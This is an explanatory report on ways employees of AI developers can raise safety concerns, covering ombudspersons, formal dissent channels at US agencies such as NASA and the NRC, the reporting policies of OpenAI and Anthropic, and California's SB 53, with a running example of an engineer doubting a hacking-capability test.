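The suggestion about test reports is what ombudspersons call a generic approach, which deals with an issue without naming anyone. *Consider Generic Options When Complainants and Bystanders Are Fearful* (Rowe, 2023) recommends it for people who are afraid of anyone learning they complained. It would suit Ruth, because so few people know about the forty-one tasks. But it may be too slow, since a new reporting rule could easily take longer than nine days. Grace could ask the head of safety to start with the tests for the coming release.

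In a 2024 survey of ombudspersons, three-quarters said a visitor had given them permission to pass on information without revealing its source, according to MIT Sloan's *The most serious cases reported by organizational ombuds*. Almost as many said they had helped a visitor to act directly, for instance by talking to a manager or using a hotline.

An ombudsperson is better suited to a half-formed concern than a hotline or a formal dissent, since a dissent requires a decision to disagree with. Ruth can tell Grace that she is uneasy about a number before she can explain why.

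### Patterns across visitors

An ombudsperson may also notice a problem that no single visitor could describe. *Identifying and Communicating the Usefulness of Organizational Ombuds* (Rowe, 2010) describes one who heard from people in many parts of an organization about strain injuries from typing after computers arrived in offices. The ombudsperson combined the reports without names and took them to managers, who set up a prevention program. Over ten years, reports of these injuries fell significantly.

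Bayes' rule shows why collecting vague concerns can be useful. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that Ruth's company is rushing its tests in general, and that a visit from someone with a vague worry about this is 1.5 times as likely if the company is rushing them as if it is not. One visit raises the chance to about 14 percent, which hardly justifies an inquiry. Five independent visits from different teams raise it to about 46 percent. Each team's manager might have heard at most one of these worries.

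Grace could then tell the board's safety committee that people on several teams think tests are too short, without giving names, teams or other identifying details. Whether she can depends on whom she reports to. *Review of the Ombudsman and Mediation function* (Roscher, 2025) found that in most UN organizations the ombudsman did not report regularly to the governing body, although a 2015 review had recommended it. If Grace reports only to a chief executive determined to keep the release date, the board may never hear about the pattern.

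### Does it work?

Much of the thinking about the role comes from Mary Rowe, who joined the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1973 as a special assistant for women and work. MIT added "ombudsperson" to her title in 1980, and she practiced there for almost 42 years, reporting directly to five presidents, according to MIT Sloan (2021). In her first months she wrote down something from almost every visit and planned to take the whole list to the president. Rowe (2022) recalls that she couldn't tell whether the concerns were representative.

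Rowe argued in 2010 that there is no single scientifically sound way to measure an ombudsperson's effectiveness. This remains difficult because the work is confidential, managers make the changes, and a good ombudsperson lets them take the credit. Her examples include a federal agency where costly discrimination complaints and requests for records fell to near zero in a new ombuds office's first year. But these are anecdotes, mostly from practitioners, and she accepts that other parts of an organization's conflict-handling system deserve some of the credit.

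Usage is easier to measure, and Roscher's review for the UN's Joint Inspection Unit gives figures for 2023. A UN employee who contests a decision usually begins the formal process by requesting a management evaluation.

| | Staff | Ombudsman requests or cases | Per 1,000 staff | Requests for management evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Secretariat | 36,757 | 2,014 | 55 | 401 |
| UN funds and programmes | 30,418 | 563 | 19 | 83 |
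| UN refugee agency | 16,021 | 634 | 40 | 90 |

At these rates, a developer with 5,000 employees would have roughly 90 to 270 cases a year, compared with about 28 hotline reports at the computer industry's rate. Most would probably have nothing to do with AI safety. The Medical College of Wisconsin's *Ombuds Annual Report 2019* shows that 54 percent of the 1,590 concerns visitors raised in 2019 were about relationships with supervisors or subordinates.

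The UN numbers are weaker evidence that ombudsmen reduce costly litigation than Roscher thought, because nobody knows what the visitors would otherwise have done. If 5 percent of the 563 cases at the funds and programmes would have become formal requests, the ombudsman prevented about 28, and if half would have, about 280. The 2015 review found that UN organizations with no informal way to resolve disputes received twice as many grievances on average, but organizations that provide one may also treat their staff better in other ways.

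In 2016, the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, reported "ample evidence" of benefits, based on surveys, interviews and case studies, according to Ombuds Blog's *ACUS Finalizes Recommendation on Use of Ombuds in Federal Agencies* (2016). There appears to be no controlled study of whether an ombudsperson brings out safety problems that an organization would otherwise miss. Employers could gather some evidence with little effort by using a question Rowe suggested for staff surveys, asking visitors whether they might have left if they had not been able to contact the ombudsperson.

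### What happened at UNESCO

UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, created an ombudsman post in 1974 and abolished it in 1992. Retired employees then served as unpaid mediators instead. UNESCO had no standard way of selecting them and didn't require professional training in mediation. Its ethics office also took on ombudsman work, which Roscher, in a 2025 review, thought came at the expense of its main duties. A feasibility study confirmed that UNESCO needed a separate ombudsman, and its executive board decided to establish one, but the post still didn't exist by the time of the review.

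Other UN bodies have weak substitutes for an ombudsperson. The International Atomic Energy Agency handles informal complaints through a unit inside human resources, whose staff may have to reveal case details to an employment tribunal. An AI developer would have the same problem if it gave someone in human resources the title of ombudsperson.

### Objections

Grace can't order anyone to rerun a test. If the head of safety ignores her, she can only go to the chief executive or the board and help Ruth make a formal report. Defenders of the role reply that an ombudsperson with the power to compel action would need evidence, records and a fair hearing for the accused, and frightened people would stop coming. This argument is convincing only if the company also has a formal channel that works.

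Reporting to the top helps, but the company still pays Grace and can put pressure on her through her contract and budget. Ombuds Blog's *New Report Outlines Reforms for UN Ombuds Network* (2025) lists short-term contracts among the UN review's concerns, and the UN's aviation agency gave its new ombudsman office no budget of its own. AI developers would create another problem if they paid Grace partly in shares. The profession's standards say an ombudsperson must not gain or lose from the outcome of a matter, and a delayed release could reduce the value of her shares, so she should receive only a salary.

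Courts may not respect Grace's promise of confidentiality. In 1991 a federal court in Missouri protected an ombudsperson at the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas from having to testify. In 1997, in another case about the company, a federal appeals court refused to recognize an ombudsman's privilege, partly because the company hadn't shown that ombudsmen settle disputes better than other methods. In February 2026 the American Bar Association urged states to pass a model law on ombuds practice, according to the International Ombuds Association, the profession's main body. Until states pass such a law, Grace would need a lawyer independent of the company's to resist demands for disclosure.

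The most important objection for quiet departure is that Grace may hear concerns that then reach nobody else and leave no record. Ruth might feel better after talking to her, do nothing more, and resign in May. Grace would remember the forty-one tasks, but she would have destroyed her notes and couldn't tell anyone about the tasks without Ruth's permission. The company could truthfully say that nobody had told it. If Ruth later claimed that the company had punished her for reporting, her visit to Grace might not count as a report.

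Grace can reduce this risk by telling Ruth at their first meeting that the visit creates no record, and by asking at their last whether she wants to create one. Ruth could write two sentences for the board, unsigned if she prefers. The choice is hers, and some visitors will refuse. An employer has to accept losing some of these concerns in exchange for hearing others that nobody would otherwise have raised.

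### Ombudspersons at AI developers

No leading AI developer is publicly known to have an organizational ombudsperson. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind answered questions about their reporting systems. "Ombudsperson" was an option in a question about who could receive reports, and none of them chose it. This is weak evidence, because only three lists of recipients appear for the four companies, and a true ombudsperson doesn't receive formal reports.

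A companion scorecard, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), gives OpenAI and Meta 10 for an "Ombudsperson Channel" and six other developers zero. It defines the channel as one run by an outside whistleblowing service, which is a hotline, so a score of 10 does not show that a developer has an ombudsperson.

Detailed public proposals for an ombudsperson at an AI developer are also hard to find. The Right to Warn signatories asked for an anonymous process, which would help someone who already knew what to say. AIWI runs a closer equivalent from outside the companies, called Third Opinion, which helps insiders ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. An outside expert can tell Ruth whether time limits often distort hacking tests, but can't quietly ask the head of safety to look at hers.

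A developer that wants an ombudsperson has to decide how much she should know about AI. UN organizations recruit from fields such as dispute resolution, law and human resources. Someone with that background could help Ruth work out what her question is, but might miss the similarity between two technical worries from different teams. American intelligence agencies have a more specialized kind of ombudsperson, the analytic ombudsman, who responds when analysts worry that colleagues aren't following professional standards of analysis. A developer could appoint a similar specialist for safety testing to work alongside a general ombudsperson.

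Smaller developers could share an ombudsperson. Two UN agencies in Geneva, the International Telecommunication Union and the World Intellectual Property Organization, agreed in 2024 to split the cost of one equally from 2026. Competing AI companies would find this harder, since each would worry about its secrets. But an ombudsperson who heard from engineers at several companies might notice that all of those companies were cutting their tests short.

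## Formal dissent channels

An ombudsperson can help Ruth work out what worries her, but the conversation leaves no record. To use a formal dissent channel, Ruth has to know which decision she disagrees with and file her disagreement under her own name. The organization records it, someone senior must give her a considered reply, and the rules forbid anyone to punish her for filing.

A formal dissent channel suits disputes in which nobody has broken a rule. If the company's safety framework doesn't cover how to score a task that runs out of time, the man who set the time limit was free to count those tasks as failures, and a hotline investigator might well close Ruth's report as unsubstantiated. In a dissent, she can argue that the score is a poor basis for releasing the model and ask someone above him to decide, without accusing him of anything.

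US federal agencies have run formal dissent channels for about fifty years. The broadest account is *Stifling Dissent*, a 2020 review by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. The State Department's channel only reports dissent to leaders, who may then do nothing about it. NASA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees the American nuclear industry, have to settle the dispute.

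| | State Department | NRC | NASA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may file | US citizens it employs directly | Employees and contractors | Members of project teams |
| Who answers | The Secretary of State's policy planning staff | A senior manager, after a panel reports | The next manager up |
| Target time | 30 to 60 days | 11 to 21 business days since March 2026, previously 135 | None |
| Appeal | None | Employees only, to the top of the agency | Level by level, up to the head of NASA |
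| Publication | After 25 years, because of a lawsuit | If the filer asks and managers agree | No central file |

### The State Department's Dissent Channel

During the Vietnam War, Secretary of State William Rogers found that he wasn't getting accurate information about events on the ground, and leaks were increasing. The State Department gave its officers a right to dissent in 1971 and formally created the Dissent Channel the next year, giving diplomats an option between silence and resignation. William Macomber, one of the department's top officials, said dissent was very important but "we want to keep it in the house."

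A diplomat can use the State Department's Dissent Channel to disagree about substantive foreign policy, but not about management or personnel. Her message goes directly to the policy planning staff without passing through her supervisors. According to the Congressional Research Service (2017), the staff acknowledges it within two working days. A reply normally follows within 60 days, though it may only repeat the existing policy. Under the department's *Foreign Affairs Manual* (1998), anyone who retaliated against a dissenter, or revealed her name or message to people with no right to know it, could be disciplined.

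Diplomats rarely use the US State Department's Dissent Channel. The Foreign Service Journal (2023) reports an average of almost nine messages a year and a record of 33 in 1977. One former officer called the channel a "nuclear option", because it goes over a supervisor's head. Colleagues may also think that someone who uses it is showing off or couldn't persuade people in the ordinary way.

### The NRC's differing professional opinions

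The NRC set up its process in 1980, a year after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. The NRC (2023) describes it in a management directive. An engineer normally starts by arguing her case to her supervisor. If that fails, she files a form describing the agency's position, why she thinks it is wrong, and what could happen if the agency keeps it. She also rates the issue's urgency, safety significance and complexity, and can list experts she would trust to review it.

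A program manager screens the form and may try to broker an agreement. If there is no agreement, the agency appoints a panel, usually of three people, including one from the engineer's list. No panel member may have authority over her. The panel writes a short summary of the issues and asks her to agree to it, which makes it harder for the panel to substitute an easier question for the one she raised. It then reads records, interviews staff and reports to a senior manager, who gives her a written decision with reasons.

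The 2023 timetable allowed 10 business days for screening, 10 for brokering, 10 to appoint the panel, 75 for its report and 30 for the decision. That adds up to 135 business days, or more than six months. An employee could then appeal, and the target for the appeal was another 77.

A weakness of the process is that the manager who decides normally heads the office that issued the disputed document and isn't bound by the panel's findings. An employee who thinks the manager is defending that office has to appeal to get a decision from someone else.

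An engineer who fears exposure can give an unsigned dissent to a manager, who files it and relays messages. The agency sends fully anonymous submissions elsewhere. Since 2006, employees have also been able to use a non-concurrence process to object to a draft document.

### Columbia and NASA's reforms

The space shuttle Columbia took off on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds later, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. NASA's engineers saw the impact on film the next day but couldn't tell how much damage it had done. They asked through three routes for the military to photograph the wing in orbit. Shuttle managers looked for a formal requirement for the pictures, found none, and dropped the request.

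Rodney Rocha, one of the engineers, wrote an email calling the refusal to seek outside help "bordering on irresponsible". He printed it and showed it to a colleague, but never sent it to the managers. He later said he hadn't wanted to jump the chain of command. On 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing during reentry, and the shuttle broke apart, killing all seven people on board.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that managers had made engineers prove the shuttle was unsafe, as managers had done before Challenger's launch. The engineers couldn't do that without the photographs, just as Ruth can't without a second run of the test. The board also objected that the shuttle program's managers controlled the schedule and budget and could waive technical requirements. Someone under pressure to launch on time could therefore excuse the program from a safety rule.

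NASA already had a Safety Reporting System, created after the Challenger accident, that lets staff report hazards anonymously by mail. But an ordinary case took nine to 18 months as of 2014, and Columbia's flight lasted 16 days. Rocha's managers also knew that he wanted pictures, so he needed a recognized way to take the disagreement above them.

NASA's two main changes were to set up a process for dissenting opinions, which it renamed Formal Dissent in 2020, and to separate technical authority from project management. According to NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*, the separation carried out the board's recommendation of an independent engineering authority.

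NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process* sets a three-part test for a dissent. The disagreement must rest on a sound rationale, the person raising it must think it important enough for higher managers to review, and she must specifically ask for that review. Preferring another option isn't enough. By this standard, Ruth's preference for harder hacking tasks wouldn't qualify as a dissent, but her objection about the forty-one unfinished tasks could.

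The two sides then write a joint document setting out the facts they agree on and each side's position, reasons and recommendations. In an emergency they can present their cases orally. A manager decides, and a dissenter who loses can appeal to higher management. At least two disputes have reached the head of the agency. Managers usually hold off on the contested decision until the dispute is resolved, but a manager may go ahead after acknowledging the risk and accepting responsibility for it.

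Technical authorities are senior specialists in engineering, safety or health who oversee projects without running them. NASA's *Technical Authority Process* cites the principle that nobody can grade their own work. According to NASA's *Waiver FAQs*, technical authorities' rulings on their own requirements bind the project manager, who can contest them through the dissent process. So when a technical authority refuses to waive a requirement, the manager who wants to launch has to file the objection, whereas in Rocha's case the engineer had to object.

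The new arrangements faced a test in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and its chief safety officer both advised against launching the shuttle Discovery until engineers had redesigned part of the tank's foam. Both put their objections on the record. The agency's head, Michael Griffin, overruled them, arguing that the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery flew in July and came back safely, but this doesn't show that the objectors were wrong, since even risky launches usually succeed. Unlike the officials who approved Challenger's launch, Griffin had heard the objections and gave a reason for rejecting them.

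### Whether dissent changes decisions

POGO found few public successes across the six agencies it reviewed, and because it reported individual cases, its findings can't be used to calculate a success rate. The NRC's process seems to have achieved the most. In 2019 an employee filed a dissent about reactor fuel. The agency rejected it, he appealed, and the agency then clarified its policies and processes. Its executive director told him that "several important changes" had resulted or soon would. This is good evidence that the filing changed how the agency works and that the option to appeal was useful, but weaker evidence that the agency reversed the position he disputed.

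In a 2013 dissent message, the State Department diplomat David Holmes argued that confused lines of authority were hampering American work in Afghanistan and Pakistan. The message reportedly reached the Secretary of State and led officials to reconsider the arrangement. About five years after the invasion of Iraq, Joseph Cassidy used the dissent channel to challenge the American embassy's political strategy there, but the strategy stayed the same. He remembers someone telling him that the National Security Council had discussed his message, but he doesn't recall a formal reply. Much later, policy planning staff told him informally that the memo had merit, just not enough to stop "the train moving down the tracks".

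People who file a dissent don't always know what it achieved. The US aid agency USAID ran its own small dissent channel, which José Garzón used in 2013 to complain that the agency employed too few Hispanic people. He felt that his dissent "bounced like a dead cat". But Donald Steinberg, the agency's deputy head when the channel began, told POGO that the agency had changed its hiring standards in response. It had been screening out applicants without a master's degree, which removed a disproportionate share of minority candidates. If both accounts are right, Garzón's dissent worked but he thought it had failed, and colleagues who heard his version would have had reason to think filing was pointless.

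All these examples are successes or failures that someone chose to talk about. A fair test would follow every dissent filed in a given period and have independent experts judge which ones deserved to succeed. A channel that changed every decision would be as suspicious as one that changed none, because some dissenters are wrong.

### What happens to the people who file

In a 2016 survey, every respondent who had filed a differing professional opinion at the NRC reported some bad consequence, such as losing responsibilities or missing out on meetings. In a 2013 survey of people who had used the non-concurrence process, 75 percent said it had led to a worse performance rating.

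These groups are small, since the NRC received a little over three differing professional opinions and almost 15 non-concurrences a year from 2010 to 2018. The people with the worst experiences may have been the most eager to answer, and respondents were judging their managers' motives for themselves. But an employee deciding whether to file will probably hear these stories without the caveats. In a broader 2015 survey, 20 percent of the agency's staff did not believe they could raise concerns without fear of retaliation.

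One dissenter, Troy Pruett, was a senior manager who directed reactor projects in one of the NRC's four regions. He wrote in 2017 that senior executives had called dissent filings "nuclear bombs" and had complained about the publicity they attracted. The agency's written policy at the time praised dissent and banned reprisals.

The State Department has sometimes protected dissenters late and done little to punish those who retaliated against them. In 1978 an employment board found that an ambassador had retaliated against Arthur Purcell, a labor officer in Australia, for using the Dissent Channel. The board removed several poor ratings from Purcell's file, but he had already retired under pressure, and the ambassador kept his post for another three years. In the 1990s the department reprimanded Jean Kennedy Smith, its ambassador to Ireland, for retaliating against two subordinates who had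 opposed her through the channel, but she kept her job.

The small number of filings is hard to interpret. Former officials told POGO that employees may not need a formal channel when they can disagree comfortably in a meeting. Filings would also be low if employees were afraid to file or thought it futile. A company could distinguish between these explanations with an anonymous survey asking staff whether they had wanted to file a dissent in the past year but decided against it.

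### Recording dissent and carrying on

Critics object that a channel like this lets an organization record a disagreement and then proceed as planned. This worry dates from the start of the State Department's channel, when the chair of the Open Forum, a staff group there, complained that the procedures did not require the department to act on dissents, according to The Foreign Service Journal. The diplomat Elizabeth Shackelford later wrote that a shredder was a more accurate picture of the channel than a suggestion box. Such a channel could be worse than none, because an engineer who has filed a dissent may feel she has done her duty and stop arguing, as the doubters in President Johnson's administration did.

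Defenders of formal dissent channels reply that a rejected dissent can still be useful to others. A new director may reconsider the problem, a board may notice that the same test has drawn three objections, and investigators can use the dissent to establish what managers knew. A manager who expects investigators to read a dissent also has a reason to think harder before rejecting it.

A record of dissent is of little use to investigators who can't read it. Thomas Boyatt, who ran the State Department's work on Cyprus, used the department's Dissent Channel to criticize American policy there after the coup and Turkish invasion of 1974. When a House committee subpoenaed his memo, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger persuaded the committee to accept a blend of several documents instead. Boyatt said the department had cut up his memo and mixed the pieces with "other drivel". The department released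 the original more than thirty years later, after losing a lawsuit.

NASA keeps no central collection of dissents, so a successor might not know that one existed. The NRC does better because filers can ask it to publish their case, and it sometimes attaches the disagreement to the decision. In a paper on reactor inspections, NRC staff told the commissioners that a formal objection had challenged part of the proposal. The commissioners could then consider the objection before they voted.

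### A channel that keeps up with releases

The NRC's old target of 135 business days for settling a dissent would have been too slow for AI companies that release a new model or major update every few weeks. Most of its cases between 2005 and 2013 took 200 to 300 days, longer than its target at the time. In March 2026 the agency shortened its targets to 11–15 business days for non-concurrences and 11–21 for differing professional opinions, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). It now ranks each dissent by safety significance, checks whether it has already dealt with the issue, and frees the reviewers from other work. Two trial cases took an average of 7.5 business days.

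Two easy cases would produce the same average as two well-run reviews. Both trials also dealt with non-concurrences, so they didn't test the new target for differing professional opinions. The agency was also under orders to license reactors faster. Its former leaders broadly favored this kind of change. *Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture* (Lutz and Cole, 2025) reports on a workshop and interviews. Participants wanted the effort spent on each dissent to match its safety significance, and they wanted ways to settle some dissents early. Most of the posts they had held were senior, including five as commissioner and four as executive director, and only one was listed as engineer. People who file dissents may have different priorities. In a 2018 survey, most of the NRC's dissenters cared more about whether the process was effective than about how fast it was.

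Ruth has nine days, which contain at most seven working days, so even the trial cases would have finished slightly too late for her. Her company could manage it with a timetable like this one:

| Working day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ruth files one page, and someone outside the release team screens it |
| 2 | Ruth and the test team write down the facts they agree on |
| 3 to 5 | Two reviewers rerun the forty-one tasks with more time |
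| 6 | The executive in charge of the release decides and gives written reasons |
| 7 | Ruth can appeal to the board's safety committee |

This works only if the company has reviewers and computing time ready before anyone files. The company should let Ruth suggest one of the reviewers, as the NRC does for its employees. It also needs to share a draft release decision early enough for her to object before the release.

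Screening concerns by safety significance is hard because the significance may itself be in dispute, as in Ruth's case. The screener should instead ask how bad the outcome would be if she were right and how much it would cost to check. Suppose a rerun would delay the release, costing $2 million, but would prevent $500 million of harm if the model is over the threshold. The rerun is worth it if the chance that the model is over the threshold is above 0.4 percent, so Ruth doesn't have to show that the model is probably dangerous.

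If the review runs late, the release should wait unless a named executive accepts the risk in writing, which is roughly NASA's rule. Without an automatic hold, a manager could defeat a dissent by delaying its review. The exception is also open to abuse, since an executive who signs before every release will soon stop thinking about the risk, as may have happened with the repeated waivers for Challenger's O-rings. The board's safety committee should receive every signed acceptance and the dissent it concerns. If the company plans to publish the model's weights, the committee should receive both before the release, because the company can't recall copies that people have downloaded.

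The workload looks manageable. The NRC now gets at most about ten dissents a year from a staff of somewhat under 3,000. At that rate, a developer with 5,000 employees would get at most about 18 a year. At the State Department's rate, it would get about two. OpenAI's review of AI safety concerns already resembles a formal dissent channel.

The NRC's surveys suggest that banning retaliation is not enough to protect filers. A year after someone files, a company could compare their ratings, pay and assignments with those of similar colleagues, and have someone outside their management line investigate any gap. With only a few filers a year, the comparison would prove little statistically, but each filer would have reason to expect that somebody was checking.

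A dissent also has to be able to continue after the person who filed it resigns. At the NRC only current employees can appeal, so if an engineer loses the first decision and quits, nobody can take the dispute further. A developer could let her finish the appeal as a former employee, subject to her duty of confidentiality, or let a colleague such as Omar take it over.

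## The reporting policies of AI developers and the law behind them

OpenAI and Anthropic have published rules on how staff can report safety concerns. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have disclosed little more than that they have such rules. Most people with a concern go to their employer first, so they usually start with its reporting rules. According to AIWI, about three-quarters of those who won whistleblower awards from the Securities and Exchange Commission in 2021 had first tried to raise the matter at work.

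### OpenAI's two procedures

The policy OpenAI (2026) issued in January has separate procedures for misconduct and AI safety concerns. Misconduct means breaking a law or a company policy, or making the workplace unsafe. A safety concern is any good-faith worry that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society.

Misconduct investigators collect documents, interview people, decide whether someone broke a rule and report to a manager who can impose discipline. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and give an update within 30 days. It warns that investigators may be unable to pursue a report that is too vague.

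At OpenAI, safety concerns go to the Compliance team, which consults experts on the subject and checks whether the right people made the decision in question "based on sufficient information". If so, Compliance can close the matter. If not, the matter can go to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation.

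The review suits Ruth's problem fairly well. If the executives approving the release believe that the model had time to finish all ninety tasks, they lack sufficient information, and Compliance should tell them. If they know about the forty-one tasks and have accepted the risk, Compliance can close the matter even if their reasoning is poor. For a safety concern, OpenAI does not promise a panel, written reasons or an appeal, all of which an engineer at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could ask for.

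Ruth might also wait a long time. The new deadlines that AIWI praised all appear in the part of the policy on misconduct. For a safety concern, OpenAI promises only to tell the reporter when the review is over, and the review could end after the release.

It isn't always clear which procedure applies to a broken safety rule. OpenAI counts "intentional violations" of its AI policies as misconduct, but it lists failure to comply with the Preparedness Framework as an example of a safety concern. A team that deliberately skipped a required test would therefore face an investigation, while a team that forgot the test might get only the lighter review. The person reporting it seldom knows whether the team skipped the test deliberately, and finding out is a large part of an investigation's purpose. The entry on AI safety in OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) covered violations of company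 policy without mentioning intent.

OpenAI forbids retaliation, including subtle kinds such as isolating someone, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management" from the definition. A harsh review a month after a report could be retaliation or performance management. Staff may also go to a government body, including Congress or the California attorney general, without telling the company first. This permission does not extend to outside evaluators or journalists, and OpenAI treats unauthorized disclosure to third parties as misconduct. The October dismissals of three safety researchers are a test of how OpenAI applies its rules on retaliation and disclosure.

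### Anthropic's narrower channel

In late 2025 Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it expected to share more about its private whistleblowing policy soon. The policy it published that December covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's voluntary safety framework. Other kinds of misconduct fall under policies that Anthropic had not published, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025).

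Staff can report anonymously through software from NAVEX. Under the December version, reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then the co-founder Jared Kaplan, and complaints about him went to the president, Daniela Amodei. She is the chief executive's sister, so an employee with a complaint about the chief executive might have wanted a different recipient. Under the February 2026 version, employees can choose another senior recipient. The board also receives quarterly updates.

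The February version also allows informal outreach, which doesn't count as a report. An engineer can ask whether something might be a breach before she accuses anyone. This is like visiting an ombudsperson, and it too may leave no record, but the person she asks is part of management.

What staff can report depends on what Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires. The company often revises the policy, which had reached version 3.4 by July 2026. If the company removes a rule, nobody can report it for breaking that rule. Part of the policy consists of recommendations for the whole industry, which are hard to breach in the ordinary sense.

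If Ruth worked at Anthropic, someone could tell her that a faulty hacking test was not an RSP matter. The company describes its anonymous reporting channel as specifically for possible violations of the RSP, and its transparency page lists the RSP's thresholds as covering chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Hacking comes under a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic uses to comply with California's SB 53.

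Anthropic may accept such reports anyway, perhaps under one of its unpublished policies. It could remove the doubt by stating in the published policy that the channel covers both frameworks.

### Four cases under both policies

Suppose that four people with different concerns each consult both policies:

| Concern | At OpenAI | At Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| A manager deliberately skips a test that the safety framework requires | A formal investigation | A report to the Responsible Scaling Officer or another senior person, if the RSP requires the test |
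| Leaders halve testing time, which no rule forbids | Compliance checks who decided and what they knew, then probably closes the matter | Outside the anonymous channel, but staff can use a general forum for safety suggestions |
| An engineer thinks a score looks too low and can't say why | Compliance may review it, but has little to work with | An informal conversation that creates no report |
| Ruth reports the forty-one tasks after resigning | Explicit coverage only under the EU appendix | No clear place in a policy written for employees and board members |

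The person who reports the skipped test has the best chance of getting a proper answer from either company, and the person who objects to shorter testing has a smaller one. OpenAI would at least check that the decision-makers had the facts, so it might discover that nobody had told them the three longest tests no longer fit in the schedule. But neither company promises that anyone will reconsider the decision on its merits.

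Anthropic's informal outreach is probably the better option for the engineer with a vague worry, because she can talk before she has to fill in a form. OpenAI encourages similar conversations in everyday work, but distinguishes them less clearly from formal reports.

The last case matters most for quiet departure. OpenAI's policy applies to employees, agents, interns and others who provide services to the company. It mentions former employees only in its EU appendix. The reporting line has a public web address, so Ruth could probably send her report from home, and somebody would probably read it. But she wouldn't know whether the company had to follow it up or whether its promises still applied to her.

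When it announced its reporting policy, OpenAI (2026) said that confidentiality agreements forbid current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. Reporting to the company is therefore one of the few safe ways for former employees to pass on technical details. In 2024, the Right to Warn signatories asked for a process open to former staff, and either company could provide one by adding former staff to the list of people who may report.

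### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 and turned some of developers' voluntary promises into legal duties. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models.

According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, any employee of a large developer is protected from retaliation for reporting what she reasonably believes to be a violation of the law, including SB 53 itself. A smaller group, whom the law calls covered employees, is also protected for reporting a danger that breaks no law, if the danger is specific, substantial and the result of a catastrophic risk.

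Covered employees are those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include a loss of control that injures someone, and theft of a model that leads to injury or damage. Ruth works on dangerous-capability tests, so she almost certainly qualifies. A security engineer who guards the models may qualify too, but a pre-training researcher like Jacob Coxon probably doesn't. A court may eventually have to decide who is covered.

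A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
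- escapes the control of its developer or user.

This definition could exclude much of what worries Ruth. She may have a catastrophic risk to report if the model might attack hospitals on its own, but the Institute for Law & AI thinks the definition doesn't cover the risk of a criminal directing it to attack them, however great the damage. Forty separate thefts of $50 million each might not count either, although they total $2 billion.

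The other way is probably safer for her. Suppose her company publishes a report that places the model below the hacking threshold only by counting forty-one interrupted tasks as failures. She can tell the attorney general that the report is misleading, or that the company broke its own framework. She needs only a reasonable belief that the company violated the law, which she can support with the log and the published sentence. She doesn't have to predict how many people the model might hurt.

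SB 53 protects specific claims better than general warnings, especially claims that compare what a company did with what it wrote. It gives little protection to someone whose only concern is that the industry is moving too fast. A company can also reduce what its staff can report by writing a vaguer framework, because vague commitments are hard to violate.

#### The anonymous channel

Large developers must give covered employees an anonymous way to report catastrophic risks and violations of SB 53. The company must update the reporter every month and tell its officers and directors every quarter about the reports and its responses. So a manager can't leave a report unanswered, and the board should eventually learn of it. But that may be too late for Ruth. If she reports nine days before a release, the next quarterly update could come almost three months after the release.

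AIWI found that OpenAI's policy did not mention the monthly updates, quarterly reports or annual notice of staff rights required by SB 53. It also found no separate procedure for complaints about senior leaders. OpenAI may do all of these things in practice, and SB 53 applies whether or not the policy mentions it. But an employee who reads only the policy wouldn't know that the company must give her monthly updates.

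Ruth may use the channel if she believes in good faith that something is wrong, but to win a retaliation case she also needs reasonable cause for that belief. Suppose she reports that a score feels too low before she has counted the tasks, and her boss works out who sent the report and demotes her. She might lose in court even though she used the channel properly. Her case would be much stronger if she had counted the tasks first.

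#### Who falls outside, and what a violation costs

California law protects employees from retaliation but generally not contractors, even though developers often hire contractors to attack their models to find weaknesses. Staff at an outside evaluator such as METR have no protection if a developer retaliates against them.

The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, while other breaches of SB 53 can cost a developer up to $1 million. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for a "large" developer, takes in $10,000 about every ten and a half minutes. A lawsuit is probably a stronger deterrent, because the employee can claim damages and ask a judge to stop the retaliation.

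Even a fully protected report may not get the test fixed. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the attorney general has no clear mandate to step in when nobody has broken the law. The state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' own reports of incidents, has no clear power to make a company change anything.

#### Which developers it covers

A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A company with 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would reach that threshold in about 29 days. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue counts as large and has the extra duties, including the anonymous channel.

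According to the Institute for Law & AI, OpenAI and xAI were the only frontier developers publicly known to qualify as of 26 January 2026, and only OpenAI counted as large. xAI probably counted as large by then too, because the law includes the revenue of affiliated companies and xAI had merged with the social network X in 2025.

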